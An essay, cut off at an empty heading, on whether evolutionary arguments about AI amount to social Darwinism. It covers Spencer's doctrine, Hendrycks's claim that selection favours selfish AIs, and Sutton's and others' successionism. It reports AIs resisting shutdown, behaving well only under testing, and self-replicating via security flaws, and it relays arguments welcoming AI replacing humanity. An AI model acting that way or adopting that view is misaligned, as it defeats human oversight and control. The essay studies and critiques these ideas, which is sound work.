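# Is it social Darwinism? The charge against evolutionary arguments about AI

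## Herbert Spencer and the meaning of social Darwinism

Social Darwinism is the view that competition among people or groups selects the better ones and that nobody should hinder it. Hardly anyone has ever called themselves a social Darwinist. Opponents use the label, above all for the English philosopher Herbert Spencer (1820–1903). Critics have recently applied it, or similar labels such as "digital eugenics", to people who describe the rise of artificial intelligence in evolutionary terms. The main targets are the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who predicts that natural selection will favour AIs over humans; the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who regards AI as humanity's proper successor; and effective accelerationism, a movement that wants developers to build AI as fast as possible with little regulation. The charge is serious because almost everyone agrees that social Darwinism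 was false and harmful. Whether it is fair depends on what social Darwinism was, which historians disagree about.

### Selection, fitness and Spencer's system

Natural selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies become more common. It occurs when the members of a population vary, pass their variations to their offspring, and multiply at different rates depending on the variant. The population then changes without anyone intending it. Fitness is how well a variant spreads in a given environment, not a measure of its worth. Fish that colonise dark caves often lose their eyes over many generations, because eyes use energy and bring no benefit there. A blind fish is fitter than a sighted one in the cave but less fit in the river outside.

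Spencer meant something much wider by evolution, and most of it did not come from Darwin. His first book, *Social Statics*, appeared in 1851, eight years before *On the Origin of Species*. In *First Principles* (1862) he tried to derive evolution from physics, and David Weinstein's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Herbert Spencer*, sets out the reasoning. In Spencer's account, force persists but spreads unevenly. A uniform mass is therefore unstable, because its parts undergo different forces and come to differ. Each cause also has several effects, so differences produce further differences at a growing rate. The universe moves from the simple and uniform to the complex and differentiated, until it reaches an equilibrium and starts to dissolve. Spencer thought the same law governed planets, species, governments, languages and art.

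Spencer applied the law to society to describe its history in stages. Kin groups multiply and interfere with one another. War then unites them into "militant" states under rigid command, and trade gradually turns these into "industrial" societies, where the state does little beyond protecting people from force and fraud. Eventually government withers away. Spencer expected some societies to displace others along the way, but he thought those that best secured individual rights would win.

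Spencer relied largely on Lamarckism to explain how individuals improve. This theory, named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, holds that parents pass on traits they have acquired through effort, so someone who practises self-restraint will have slightly more restrained children. Spencer also accepted natural selection, but argued in 1886 that it matters less, and the inheritance of acquired traits more, as mental and moral capacities develop. Leonard (2009), in *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism*, stresses how much this differs from Darwin's view. Spencer's people improve themselves by conscious effort and the species progresses as a result, whereas Darwin's theory starts from chance variation and does not guarantee progress.

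Spencer nonetheless coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", five years after the *Origin* and in response to reading it, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project. In a letter of 2 July 1866, Alfred Russel Wallace complained to Darwin that intelligent readers kept misunderstanding "natural selection" because the term suggested that Nature picks favourites. Wallace thought that unfavourable variants simply die out. Darwin considered Spencer's phrase as an alternative in his reply of 5 July, and adopted it in the fifth edition of the *Origin* in 1869. The new phrase avoided the misreading Wallace described but invited a worse one, because "fittest" sounds like praise.

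### The case against poor relief

The passages that made Spencer notorious come mostly from *Social Statics*. English parishes supported the destitute through a compulsory local tax, and Spencer wanted the system abolished. He argued that hardship weeds a society as predators weed the sick and slow out of a herd, and that relief lets the reckless multiply while the tax makes it harder for the prudent to raise a family. He also made a Lamarckian argument that human beings are still adapting to civilised life, that want forces them to adapt, and that relief only postpones pain that somebody must bear later. Spencer added that compulsory charity dulls sympathy, on which moral progress depends, and that it only shifts distress from one person to another, because the money taken for a pauper would otherwise have paid another worker's wages.

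Spencer was open about the consequences. He concedes in the chapter that it seems hard that widows and orphans should have to struggle for life or death, yet he calls such fatalities "full of the highest beneficence". He is blunter in a later chapter against public health laws, where he writes of people not complete enough to live that "they die, and it is best they should die."

In the next paragraph of that chapter, Spencer partly qualifies this, saying it is proper for people's spontaneous sympathy to soften the process. *Social Statics* approves of private charity that helps people to help themselves, including victims of accidents, people ruined by the dishonesty of others, and even spendthrifts who have already suffered for their spending. Spencer objected to compulsion on the basis of what the book calls the law of equal freedom, under which each person may do as they will, provided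 they do not infringe the same freedom in anyone else. Spencer also used that law to argue against privilege. If rights depended on merit, someone would have to measure merit, and Spencer asked what multiple of a seamstress's liberties a banker should have.

Spencer also opposed imperialism. In the chapter on colonies, he condemns European conquest at length, from Caribbean peoples worked to death in mines to the treachery of the East India Company, and presents Pennsylvania, which private settlers founded without an army, as the decent alternative. But later in the same book he writes that the predatory instinct had served civilisation by "clearing the earth of inferior races of men", and that in most cases the conquered had given way to their superiors. This is approval of past conquest, though Spencer adds that it does not excuse new conquests, because continuing to conquer corrupts people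 once they can see that it is wrong.

Weinstein's entry calls the usual picture of Spencer as a coarse social Darwinist quite wrong, and attributes much of the nastier rhetoric to a late polemic against socialism, *The Man Versus the State* (1884). An essay in that book, *The Coming Slavery*, does refer to "swarms of good-for-nothings". But *Social Statics* came out thirty-three years earlier, and its harshest sentences follow from Spencer's theory. The fairest reading is probably that Spencer was a liberal who believed that unrelieved hardship improves the human stock, but who wanted nobody to inflict it on purpose.

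### Why the view collapsed

Spencer's argument lost its scientific support first. In 1889 the German biologist August Weismann reported that mice whose tails he had cut off still bore young with normal tails, and many readers took this as a refutation of Lamarckism. A Lamarckian could answer that cutting off a tail does not test whether changes acquired through effort are inherited, and Spencer kept defending his view through the 1890s. But modern genetics offered no mechanism for the kind of inheritance he needed. Without one, a labourer who learns thrift through hardship cannot pass it on biologically. The labourer's children can learn thrift from their parents, but they can also learn it at school.

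The problem with the remaining idea, weeding out, is the meaning of fitness. Fitness is relative to an environment, so surviving a Victorian slum shows only that a person could survive there. Surviving cholera, for example, depended a good deal on which pump a household drew its water from, though Spencer thought that epidemics single out the intemperate and the debilitated.

Selection need not reward ruthlessness either. The Russian naturalist and anarchist Peter Kropotkin argued in *Mutual Aid* (1902) that animals compete with their own kind only in exceptional periods, and that natural selection continually favors ways of avoiding competition. In *Social Darwinism Revisited*, the economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2024) points out that Kropotkin presented this as a development of Darwin's own remarks on cooperation in *The Descent of Man*. Hodgson adds that this account still involves competition,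 since groups whose members help each other outdo groups whose members do not. Even so, anyone who wants to base social policy on biology must first explain why they choose Spencer's policy over Kropotkin's.

The ethical objections begin before Spencer, with David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap. "The weak die out" does not imply "it is best that they die out" without a further premise about what is good. The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, argued in the lecture "Evolution and Ethics" (1893) that moral progress consists in checking the struggle for existence at every step, and that someone who imitates the struggle has misunderstood what morality is for. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore used Spencer as his chief example of what he called the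 naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of defining "good" as some other property, such as "more evolved". It is plainly worth asking whether a more evolved society is a good one, which it would not be if the two terms meant the same thing.

Spencer was not a very good example of someone deriving moral conclusions from facts alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, he answered Huxley that "fittest" and "best" are not equivalent, and agreed that among human beings ethics comes to check the struggle. Spencer was a kind of utilitarian. In a letter to John Stuart Mill in the 1860s, he accepted happiness as the ultimate end of morality, and differed from Jeremy Bentham's followers only in wanting to reach it through fixed rules deduced from the laws of life. So the argument in *Social Statics* has a moral premise, and Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is not enough to refute it.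 The premise is that the happiness of future generations justifies leaving the present poor to their fate. One may well find that monstrous, but it is a moral view, not a logical error. The argument against the poor law also needs the factual claim that leaving people to their fate makes their descendants happier, and that claim fails because the biology behind it is wrong.

Through politics, social Darwinism merged in the public mind with eugenics, racism and finally Nazism. Eugenics, at least, is different. It means deliberately controlling who reproduces in order to change a population, whereas the social Darwinist wants to leave competition alone. Leonard quotes the British socialist Sidney Webb as holding that no consistent eugenicist can believe in laissez-faire, since a eugenicist "must interfere, interfere, interfere!" In *Mistaking Eugenics for Social Darwinism*, Leonard found that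 the keenest eugenicists among economists in the United States included the progressives who led the campaign for labour reform. Royal Meeker, later the country's Commissioner of Labor, favoured a minimum wage in 1910 partly because it would put the "inefficient" out of work, so that the state could support them and stop them from having children.

The views of the sociologist Edward A. Ross show how much the two doctrines can differ. Ross feared that immigrants were better adapted to industrial capitalism than Anglo-Saxon Americans and would outbreed them. In his racist scheme the fitter group was the inferior one, so he thought the state had to intervene. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes is another example. He wrote in a 1905 dissent that the American constitution does not enact Spencer's *Social Statics*, and in 1927 he wrote the Supreme Court's opinion upholding compulsory sterilisation.

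The link with Nazism is harder to judge. The historian Mike Hawkins wrote in 1997 that Hitler consistently adhered to the premises of social Darwinism. Hodgson replies that *Mein Kampf* mentions neither Darwin nor evolution, and that Hitler did not believe humans had evolved from apes. Robert J. Richards observes in an essay that most scholars of Hitler's reign claim no strong link with Darwin's biology, but often invoke the "vague concept" of social Darwinism. According to the historian Diane Paul, most historians think that Darwin's theory has something to do with social Darwinism and eugenics but does not lead directly to them.

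### Was anyone a social Darwinist?

The modern use of the term dates from *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944), in which the historian Richard Hofstadter portrayed Spencer and the Yale sociologist William Graham Sumner as the leaders of a movement that had used Darwin to defend unrestrained capitalism. Hofstadter did not blame Darwin, and granted that Kropotkin's reading of Darwin's theory was as logical as Sumner's. The book sold about 200,000 copies between 1955 and 1992.

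Later historians doubted that any such movement had existed. Robert Bannister, who led the revision, proposed in the 1988 preface to *Social Darwinism* that scholars ask how people used the label in debate rather than who was a social Darwinist. He found the term four times in the *New York Times* between the middle of the nineteenth century and 1940. Hodgson's *Social Darwinism in Anglophone Academic Journals* (2004) searched JSTOR, a large database of scholarly journals, and found that the term was rare before the 1940s and almost always hostile. Only one author, writing about eugenics, was openly in favour of social Darwinism. The main early users of the term were critics of war and nationalism, many of them writing in French or Italian, and Hodgson found nobody who applied it to Spencer or Sumner before 1933.

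Leonard counts 49 articles and reviews that use the term "social Darwinism" from 1916 to 1943, and 4,258 from 1944 to 2007. The database holds far more material from the later period, so the raw numbers exaggerate the increase, but the term still became between seven and eight times as common as a share of everything published. A third of the later items mention Spencer or Sumner. Leonard adds that American businessmen very rarely cited Darwin to defend their fortunes; they preferred to appeal to religion, the common good and tales of self-made men.

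Word counts show when people used the term, but they cannot show when people held the view, as Leonard admits. Hawkins, and more recently O'Connell and Ruse (2021) in *Social Darwinism*, instead start from a definition and trace the idea through the people who fit it. Hodgson objects that historians using this method find whatever they have decided to look for, and Hawkins's definition includes William James and John Dewey, which does suggest that it is too broad. Hodgson also emphasizes the communist sympathies of several people who applied the label to Spencer and Sumner. But a label can be accurate whatever the motives of the people who apply it, and *Social Statics* does contain the passages about the poor. The revisionists seem right that there was no school and not much of a following, but they have not shown that nobody held the view.

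The scope of the term "social Darwinism" has changed. The sociologist Talcott Parsons, writing in 1932, applied it to any use of variation and selection to explain social change. By that standard, a historian who says that efficient firms displace inefficient ones is a social Darwinist, whether or not the historian approves. Hofstadter used the term more narrowly, for people who thought the competition was good. An accuser can therefore show that someone fits the broad meaning and then condemn them as if they fit the narrow one.

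### Four claims

To prevent that, it helps to split the charge. The division that follows is this reference's own.

1. The selection claim: selection operates on societies, firms or machines much as it does on organisms.
2. The superiority claim: whatever wins the competition is better or higher than what loses.
3. The approval claim: the outcome of selection is good, or people ought to welcome it.
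4. The non-interference claim: people should therefore not obstruct or correct the process.

From here on, "social Darwinism" means all four claims together. Spencer held all four, though he applied non-interference only to the state and not to private kindness. Ross held only the selection claim. One can also oppose interference for reasons unrelated to evolution, as Spencer did when he appealed to equal freedom.

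None of these claims implies the next. The blind cave fish shows that being favored by selection does not make something superior. A winner might be superior in some respect and its victory still be a disaster for everyone else, so one can call it superior without approving of its victory. And someone who welcomes an outcome may still want to make the process less harsh, or to speed it up.

Resemblance to a discredited view does not by itself refute an argument. An argument fails because a premise is false or a step does not follow, and some objections to Spencer apply more widely than others. Weismann's experiments on mice were evidence against the idea that animals inherit the effects of their parents' efforts, but they have no bearing on software, which can pass on what it has learned to every copy. Hume's point applies to any argument that moves from what will happen to what should. The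 association with Nazism is a reason for care, but it is not evidence about whether selection acts on machines. A critic who accuses a living author of social Darwinism therefore has to show which of the four claims the author holds and that the old objection to it also applies to AI.

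## Predicting selection without approving of it: Dan Hendrycks

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition between companies and between armies will tend to produce AI systems that act against human interests, and that people should try to prevent this. He made the same case later that year in *Time* magazine, in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*.

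### The argument

The paper's premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish. An agent here is an AI system that pursues goals with some independence, for example by running a marketing campaign.

For the first premise, Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin, who in 1970 stated three conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks calls them variation, retention and differential fitness. Retention is broader than biological inheritance because it requires only that later individuals resemble earlier ones.

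Genes do not appear in these conditions or in the Price equation, which describes in general mathematical terms how selection changes a population. When copies inherit a trait unchanged, the equation is Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄, where z measures the trait, w is the number of copies an individual contributes to the next generation, and the bars mark averages. This means that a trait becomes more common if the individuals that have it leave more copies than average.

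Hendrycks thinks AIs meet all three conditions. They vary because armies, companies and private users want different things and adapt their systems accordingly. Developers often build a new system out of an older one, and even when they train one from scratch they reuse designs and data that worked before, which is enough for retention. People also adopt some systems far more than others. The *Time* article gives the example of algorithms that recommend posts and videos. Platforms keep and refine the ones that hold users' attention, drop the rest, and so end up with the most addictive.

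The conditions for natural selection are very easy to meet. Hendrycks points out that web browsers meet them, so meeting them does not by itself make a technology dangerous. The danger depends on how strong the selection is, which he expects to depend on how many different AIs there are, how fast they change and how fiercely their owners compete.

In the second premise, "selfish" is a technical term for behaviour that spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends anything. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, after which the mothers mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would spread less, though lions know nothing about genes. Hendrycks likewise calls an AI selfish if it takes over a task and leaves a person jobless, even if it has no idea what a person is. An AI that helps other AIs but not humans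 also counts as selfish.

Hendrycks thinks companies would adopt such systems because constraints cost money. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it. A company that checks each decision its AIs make will be slower than one that does not, and after some months without a mistake the checking looks like waste. Operators will also tend to keep the systems that are inconvenient to switch off. Armies face the same problem with higher stakes. Hendrycks imagines commanders who may well accept a 10% chance of losing control of their autonomous weapons because they see a 100% chance of losing the war if they hold back while the enemy does not.

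Evolution has also produced cooperation, as Kropotkin insisted. Hendrycks devotes a section to whether this would help humans, and thinks it mostly would not. Animals return favours when each has something to offer, but humans would have little to offer AIs that outperform them at everything. Animals also help their relatives, but an AI's relatives are other AIs. Groups of cooperators beat groups of cheats, but a group of AIs might do better without any human members.

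### How the rules decide which agents are fittest

Hendrycks does not put numbers on this argument, but a simple calculation illustrates it. Suppose that 1% of the agents in a market are unconstrained, meaning they will break the rules when it benefits them, and the other 99% are constrained and will not. The constrained agents grow in number by 10% a round and the unconstrained ones by 20%. Each round then multiplies the ratio of unconstrained to constrained agents by 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so it reaches 1 after ln 99 / ln(1.2/1.1) ≈ 52.8 rounds, and the unconstrained agents are in the majority after 53. By then the constrained agents have become a minority, even though nobody has harmed them and there are about 156 times as many of them as at the start.

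Suppose instead that a regulator fines rule-breaking from the beginning, and that the fines cut the growth of the unconstrained agents to 5%. The ratio of unconstrained to constrained agents then shrinks by nearly 5% a round, and the unconstrained agents' share falls towards zero. In the Price equation, the covariance between rule-breaking and growth has changed from positive to negative. A weaker penalty that cut their growth only to 12% would postpone their majority to about round 255. If the regulator waited until round 53 to impose the full penalty, it would take about a hundred more rounds to bring the unconstrained agents back down to 1%. The agents' honesty is the same in all these cases. Which of them is "fittest" depends on the rules that people set, and is not evidence of merit.

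An experiment with real language models produced a similar reversal. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of twenty agents that ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each round, the agents got an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose prompts were reworded versions of the most profitable survivors' prompts. In one market, agents paid 500 units for a wrong answer, while in the other they instead paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

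After 25 rounds, average accuracy in the first market had risen from 37% to 94%. In the second it had fallen from 37% to 10%, and surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Language models do better at arithmetic when they write out their working, so charging for words selected against correct answers, although no rule in that market concerned correctness. The rewording itself did not cause the collapse, since accuracy if anything drifted upwards in a control group where the experimenters removed agents at random. The agents cannot have schemed either, because they never learned the rules or how well they were doing. The set-up is highly artificial, and paying customers would presumably notice if nine answers in ten were wrong. But the experiment shows that opposite kinds of agent can be the fittest under slightly different rules, and that whoever writes the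 rules can favour a bad trait by accident.

### The paper and the four claims

No named critic seems to have called this paper social Darwinism, but its vocabulary leaves it open to the charge, so it is worth checking against the four claims.

Hendrycks makes the selection claim. An appendix lists ten kinds of things that evolve in his sense, including legal systems, political parties, languages, musical genres and car designs. That makes him a social Darwinist by Talcott Parsons's broad definition, which does not imply blame.

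Hendrycks rejects the approval claim. He describes remarks by Google co-founder Larry Page and the computer scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton in favour of AI succeeding humanity, calls such views "deeply alarming", and says that many of these thinkers seem to conflate evolution with progress and goodness. He points out that evolution left humans with an appetite for sugar that makes them ill where food is plentiful, and that it reinforced racism and xenophobia. Evolution would not be good for the AIs either, because arms races waste resources and often leave every side no better off, so AIs that evolved freely might end up in permanent conflict.

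Hendrycks argues against non-interference. He compares evolution to a market, where competition leads to fraud and monopoly unless somebody regulates it. He wants governments to oversee AI as they oversee aviation, and companies and countries to cooperate so closely that the pressure to compete disappears. He concludes that people can "escape and thwart Darwinian logic", which is close to what Huxley told his audience in 1893.

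The superiority claim is less clear-cut. Hendrycks expects AIs to win because they will be better than humans at almost everything, but he does not infer that they would be worth more. In the caption to a diagram of evolving things, he writes that the arrow "does not necessarily indicate superiority but indicates time". One of his main examples of an idea that spread very successfully is Nazism, which was a catastrophe for its victims and for millions of the Germans it was supposed to benefit.

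A critic could still quote the appendix, where Hendrycks writes that legal systems "that are more fair and efficient tend to survive". This is the superiority claim, at least as applied to law, and he gives no evidence for it. English common law reached much of the world through the British Empire, for reasons that had little to do with its fairness. The remark is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where he argues that selection tends to reward those who exploit others. A critic could point to Spencer's phrase in the conclusion as well, but Hendrycks uses it to warn of a "survival-of-the-fittest dynamic", not to endorse one. His argument doesn't depend on the remark about law, and even someone who believed that fairer laws tend to last could want to reform the unfair ones.

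Hendrycks's argument is probably closer in form to Edward Ross's than to Spencer's. Ross wanted the state to act against immigrants because he thought them fitter. Hendrycks thinks that AIs will become fitter than humans, compares them to an invasive species, and recommends that people "cull unsafe AI agents" and avoid giving AIs rights for several decades. Deciding which agents get copied is selective breeding, the opposite of laissez-faire. But Ross was wrong in what he believed about immigrants and what he was willing to do to them, and software does not obviously have the moral claims that immigrants have. The comparison would become uncomfortable if AIs could suffer, and Hendrycks advises developers not to build any that can.

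### Breeding or wild evolution?

Published criticism of the paper concerns its facts more than its morals. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had not built a formal model, since such models are common in evolutionary biology and economics. Cowen wanted a model to reflect that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and that few employers want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to reflect that people can give AIs incentives through contracts, as they do with human employees, and can stop investing in those that shirk. He granted that both points might hold only for a time.

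The request is fair, because the example with growth rates of 10% and 20% depends entirely on those rates, and Hendrycks doesn't estimate them. But he does answer the first suggestion in his paper, where he says that an AI can win customers by merely seeming useful. For example, it could please people with flattery or addictive videos.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) develop the point about human choice much further in *The Selfish Machine*, where they argue that AI development resembles domestication more than evolution in the wild. In an essay also called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) accepts that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions, but replies that dogs meet them too. Breeders have made most dogs friendly by refusing to breed from the ones that attack people. Lewontin's conditions require only that some variants leave more descendants, whatever the reason. Boudry thinks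 the reason is crucial, because blind selection tends to produce selfishness, whereas selection by a breeder produces what the breeder wants. Biologists call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that test AIs are domesticated, because companies decide which models to develop and release.

Boudry does not think that fierce competition between companies changes this, because customers reward safety. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer. Hendrycks uses the same industry to argue for regulation, crediting its safety record to the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves new aircraft before they enter service. Aviation may be a poor guide to AI on either account, because plane crashes are widely reported, while a user may never find out that an AI has deceived them.

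Hendrycks anticipated the objection from artificial selection in the appendix to his paper, where he argues that breeders under competitive pressure have little real choice. If a company picks the AI that will keep it in business, competition has in effect determined the choice, so he regards nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. A developer who resists the pressure and breeds for docility achieves little if a rival's less scrupulous agents take over the market. Breeders can also select only against traits they can detect. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests, and Hendrycks suggests that a capable AI might likewise behave well until its testing was over.

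This reply shows that human control over copying does not guarantee safety, but not that competition favours AIs that harm people. If customers reward docility and can recognise it, competition will force companies to breed docile AIs. Part of the problem is that the definition of selfishness is broad enough to cover an AI that spreads because people find it charming. On that definition, it is almost a tautology that selection favours the selfish. To reach his conclusion, Hendrycks needs the narrower claim that selection will favour AIs that spread in ways that harm humans. Whether that claim is true depends on what buyers can observe and what regulators punish.

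In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels discussed control in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide what counts as fit and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They do not find the breeder scenario very reassuring, because farmers have bred cattle for traits such as milk yield, which do not help a cow escape, while AI developers select for intelligence, which might well help an AI escape. Pilgrim and colleagues saw the same mechanism on a small scale when they penalized the use of words and lost accuracy. The three scientists also warn, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*,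 that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Boudry answered in the same journal that uncontrolled evolution would indeed be dangerous, but that the three had overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) pointed out that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and have exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They conceded that evolution did not cause this. They also appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no excuse for delay when the damage might be irreversible. That may be a good reason to regulate, but it does not show how strongly selection acts on AIs now. In the later *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers "nothing much". If so, that is some reassurance about AIs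 plotting against people, but less about selection, since bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without wanting anything.

The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to keep reproduction under complete human control. The two sides have not agreed on how to tell when humans are losing that control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but argue that regulators will struggle to apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks on AI. It would examine both the model and the whole system of agents around it.

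## AI as the next step in evolution: Richard Sutton and successionism

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and in 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Hendrycks called his views deeply alarming, but both men expect AIs to become more capable than people and to gain power as a result, and both think a divided world will struggle to prevent this. Sutton thinks people should be glad about it. His view is a form of successionism, which holds that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place.

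### The argument that succession is inevitable

Sutton set out his reasoning in 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, asked him about AI succession. The argument has four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
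3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is "sort of inevitable", whether to AI or to what he calls "AI-enabled, augmented humans". Patel accepted all four premises.

The first premise is true but probably too weak to support Sutton's conclusion. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though they had no world government or shared view of how to run the world. AI is a much harder case, because a country that held back would give up far more than one that stopped using a cheap refrigerant. Still, Sutton needs to show that countries cannot agree to hold back on AI in particular, and he doesn't argue for that. Hendrycks starts from similar divisions and concludes that governments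 should try to overcome them.

The fourth premise is a version of the selection claim. Among people, intelligence often doesn't bring power. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not get to decide how to use it, and Sutton himself says later in the interview that most of humanity has no influence over who controls such weapons. The premise is more plausible as a claim about species, since humans have more power than chimpanzees. But chimpanzees did not build humans or have any say in what humans would want. Sutton's premise is plausible for AIs that pursue their own goals and compete for resources, and much less so for AIs that stay under human direction. He therefore needs something like Hendrycks's argument that competition will push people to loosen their control.

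It is also hard to reconcile with what Sutton has said about power elsewhere. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in Toronto at which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed and, in Rifat's paraphrase, said that he aimed to develop approaches that avoid dominance. The historical claim is doubtful. Polynesian settlers in New Zealand hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction within about two centuries, presumably without wanting it gone. And if the most intelligent beings are bound to end up with the power, they will decide whether to dominate everyone else. Sutton argued in Toronto that people with different goals manage to live together peacefully, so people and AIs could too. But people are roughly equal in strength and usually need something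 from one another, whereas AIs, as Hendrycks argued about cooperation, might need nothing from humans.

### Why Sutton welcomes it

Sutton told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes, and then gave separate reasons to "think positively about it". One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building an intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities.

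Sutton finds another reason in what he calls the point of view of the universe. Humans, animals and plants are replicators, which make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents can produce an intelligent child but cannot explain the child's intelligence. Sutton argues that engineers who design an intelligence will understand it, so they can change it in ways and at speeds that reproduction does not allow. Eventually AIs will design other AIs. He counts the arrival of designed beings as one of four great stages of the universe: dust gave rise to stars, stars made the planets on which life arose, and life is now producing designed beings.

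This resembles Spencer's cosmic evolution more than anything in Darwin. The contrast between replication and design is also less sharp than Sutton makes it. Developers train today's AIs on huge amounts of data and only partly understand how the resulting systems work. AIs are also easy to copy, and earlier in the same interview Sutton imagines them spawning copies of themselves to go off and learn. Designed beings that copy themselves are replicators too, so selection could still act on them.

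Sutton's third reason is that people can regard AIs as their offspring and take pride in what they achieve, or regard them as alien and be horrified. He says this feels to him like a choice. Patel objected that kinship is not enough, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand the future to them. Sutton replied that most people have little control over the world as it is, that its present state is "pretty bad", and that humans should not feel entitled to a good future merely because they were here first. Patel then suggested that people could at least give AIs good values, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values, but agreed that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

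He was less reassuring to David A. Price, who interviewed him for a *Wall Street Journal* essay that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length. Sutton asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton said that there is nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. If humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". That is a large "if", but extermination is nothing like voluntary change. The comparison with children doesn't help his case much either. Parents have no off button, but a grown child who turns violent still faces the police and the courts, and no child grows up to be more powerful than everyone else put together.

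### Three grounds for welcoming AI's victory

Successionists tend to conflate three different reasons for welcoming succession, and only one depends on the approval claim, that the outcome of selection is good.

Larry Page is the clearest advocate of the idea that AI is evolution's next step. According to Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, Page argued that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The book, as quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, says he also thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free rather than trying to stop them. In Price's summary of the same conversation, Page wanted to "let the best minds win". If these reports are accurate, Page made all four claims of social Darwinism: minds compete, the best ones win, their victory is desirable, and restraining them would be wrong. But these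 are second-hand reports of a conversation, and Page might put his view more carefully in print.

Jürgen Schmidhuber similarly says that humans will not remain the crown of creation but can find grandeur in being a small part of a universe that is growing more complex. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay in The New Atlantis, gives an older example, quoting the biologist Gregory Paul and the AI expert Earl Cox as expecting "a better and more competitive organism" to crowd humans out. It objects that helping to bring about one's own extinction makes little sense even in evolutionary terms. The objection is fair, because organisms that step aside for their competitors leave fewer descendants, so nobody can claim to be following evolution's example by doing it.

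A different reason for wanting AI to succeed humans is that AIs might be morally better or have richer experiences. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises symposia on the "Worthy Successor", his term for an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Sigal Samuel attended the one at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 and described it in the Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humanity carries it like a torch. If AIs could carry it much further, and feel kinds of bliss that humans cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let them? Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes him to mean that humans are morally obliged to create their own superiors and then make way for them.

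Faggella's view differs from Page's in the case where AIs defeat humanity and turn out to feel nothing. Anyone who welcomes whatever evolution produces next would have to welcome this outcome, but Faggella could call it a catastrophe, because the flame would have gone out. He ranks AIs above humans, but he doesn't infer their rank from their victory. The weakness of his view is that somebody has to judge whether a successor is worthy before handing the world over to it. *The New Atlantis* points out that this would be hard, since a lemur could hardly have imagined a good human life, and people may be no better placed to judge the lives of machines.

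The remaining reason is that AIs are humanity's descendants. The roboticist Hans Moravec called them "mind children" in the 1980s, and at drinks after the New York symposium a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that the human spirit would live on in AIs because developers had trained them on human writing. This reason does not depend on the approval claim, since parents do not normally love their children for outcompeting others. But if people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring, as in Sutton's version, then the fact that AIs are their offspring cannot justify that choice.

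Sutton draws on all three reasons. His account of the universe's four stages belongs with Page's argument, his talk of offspring belongs with Moravec's, and his remark about the best possible universe is closer to Faggella's.

### What the critics call it

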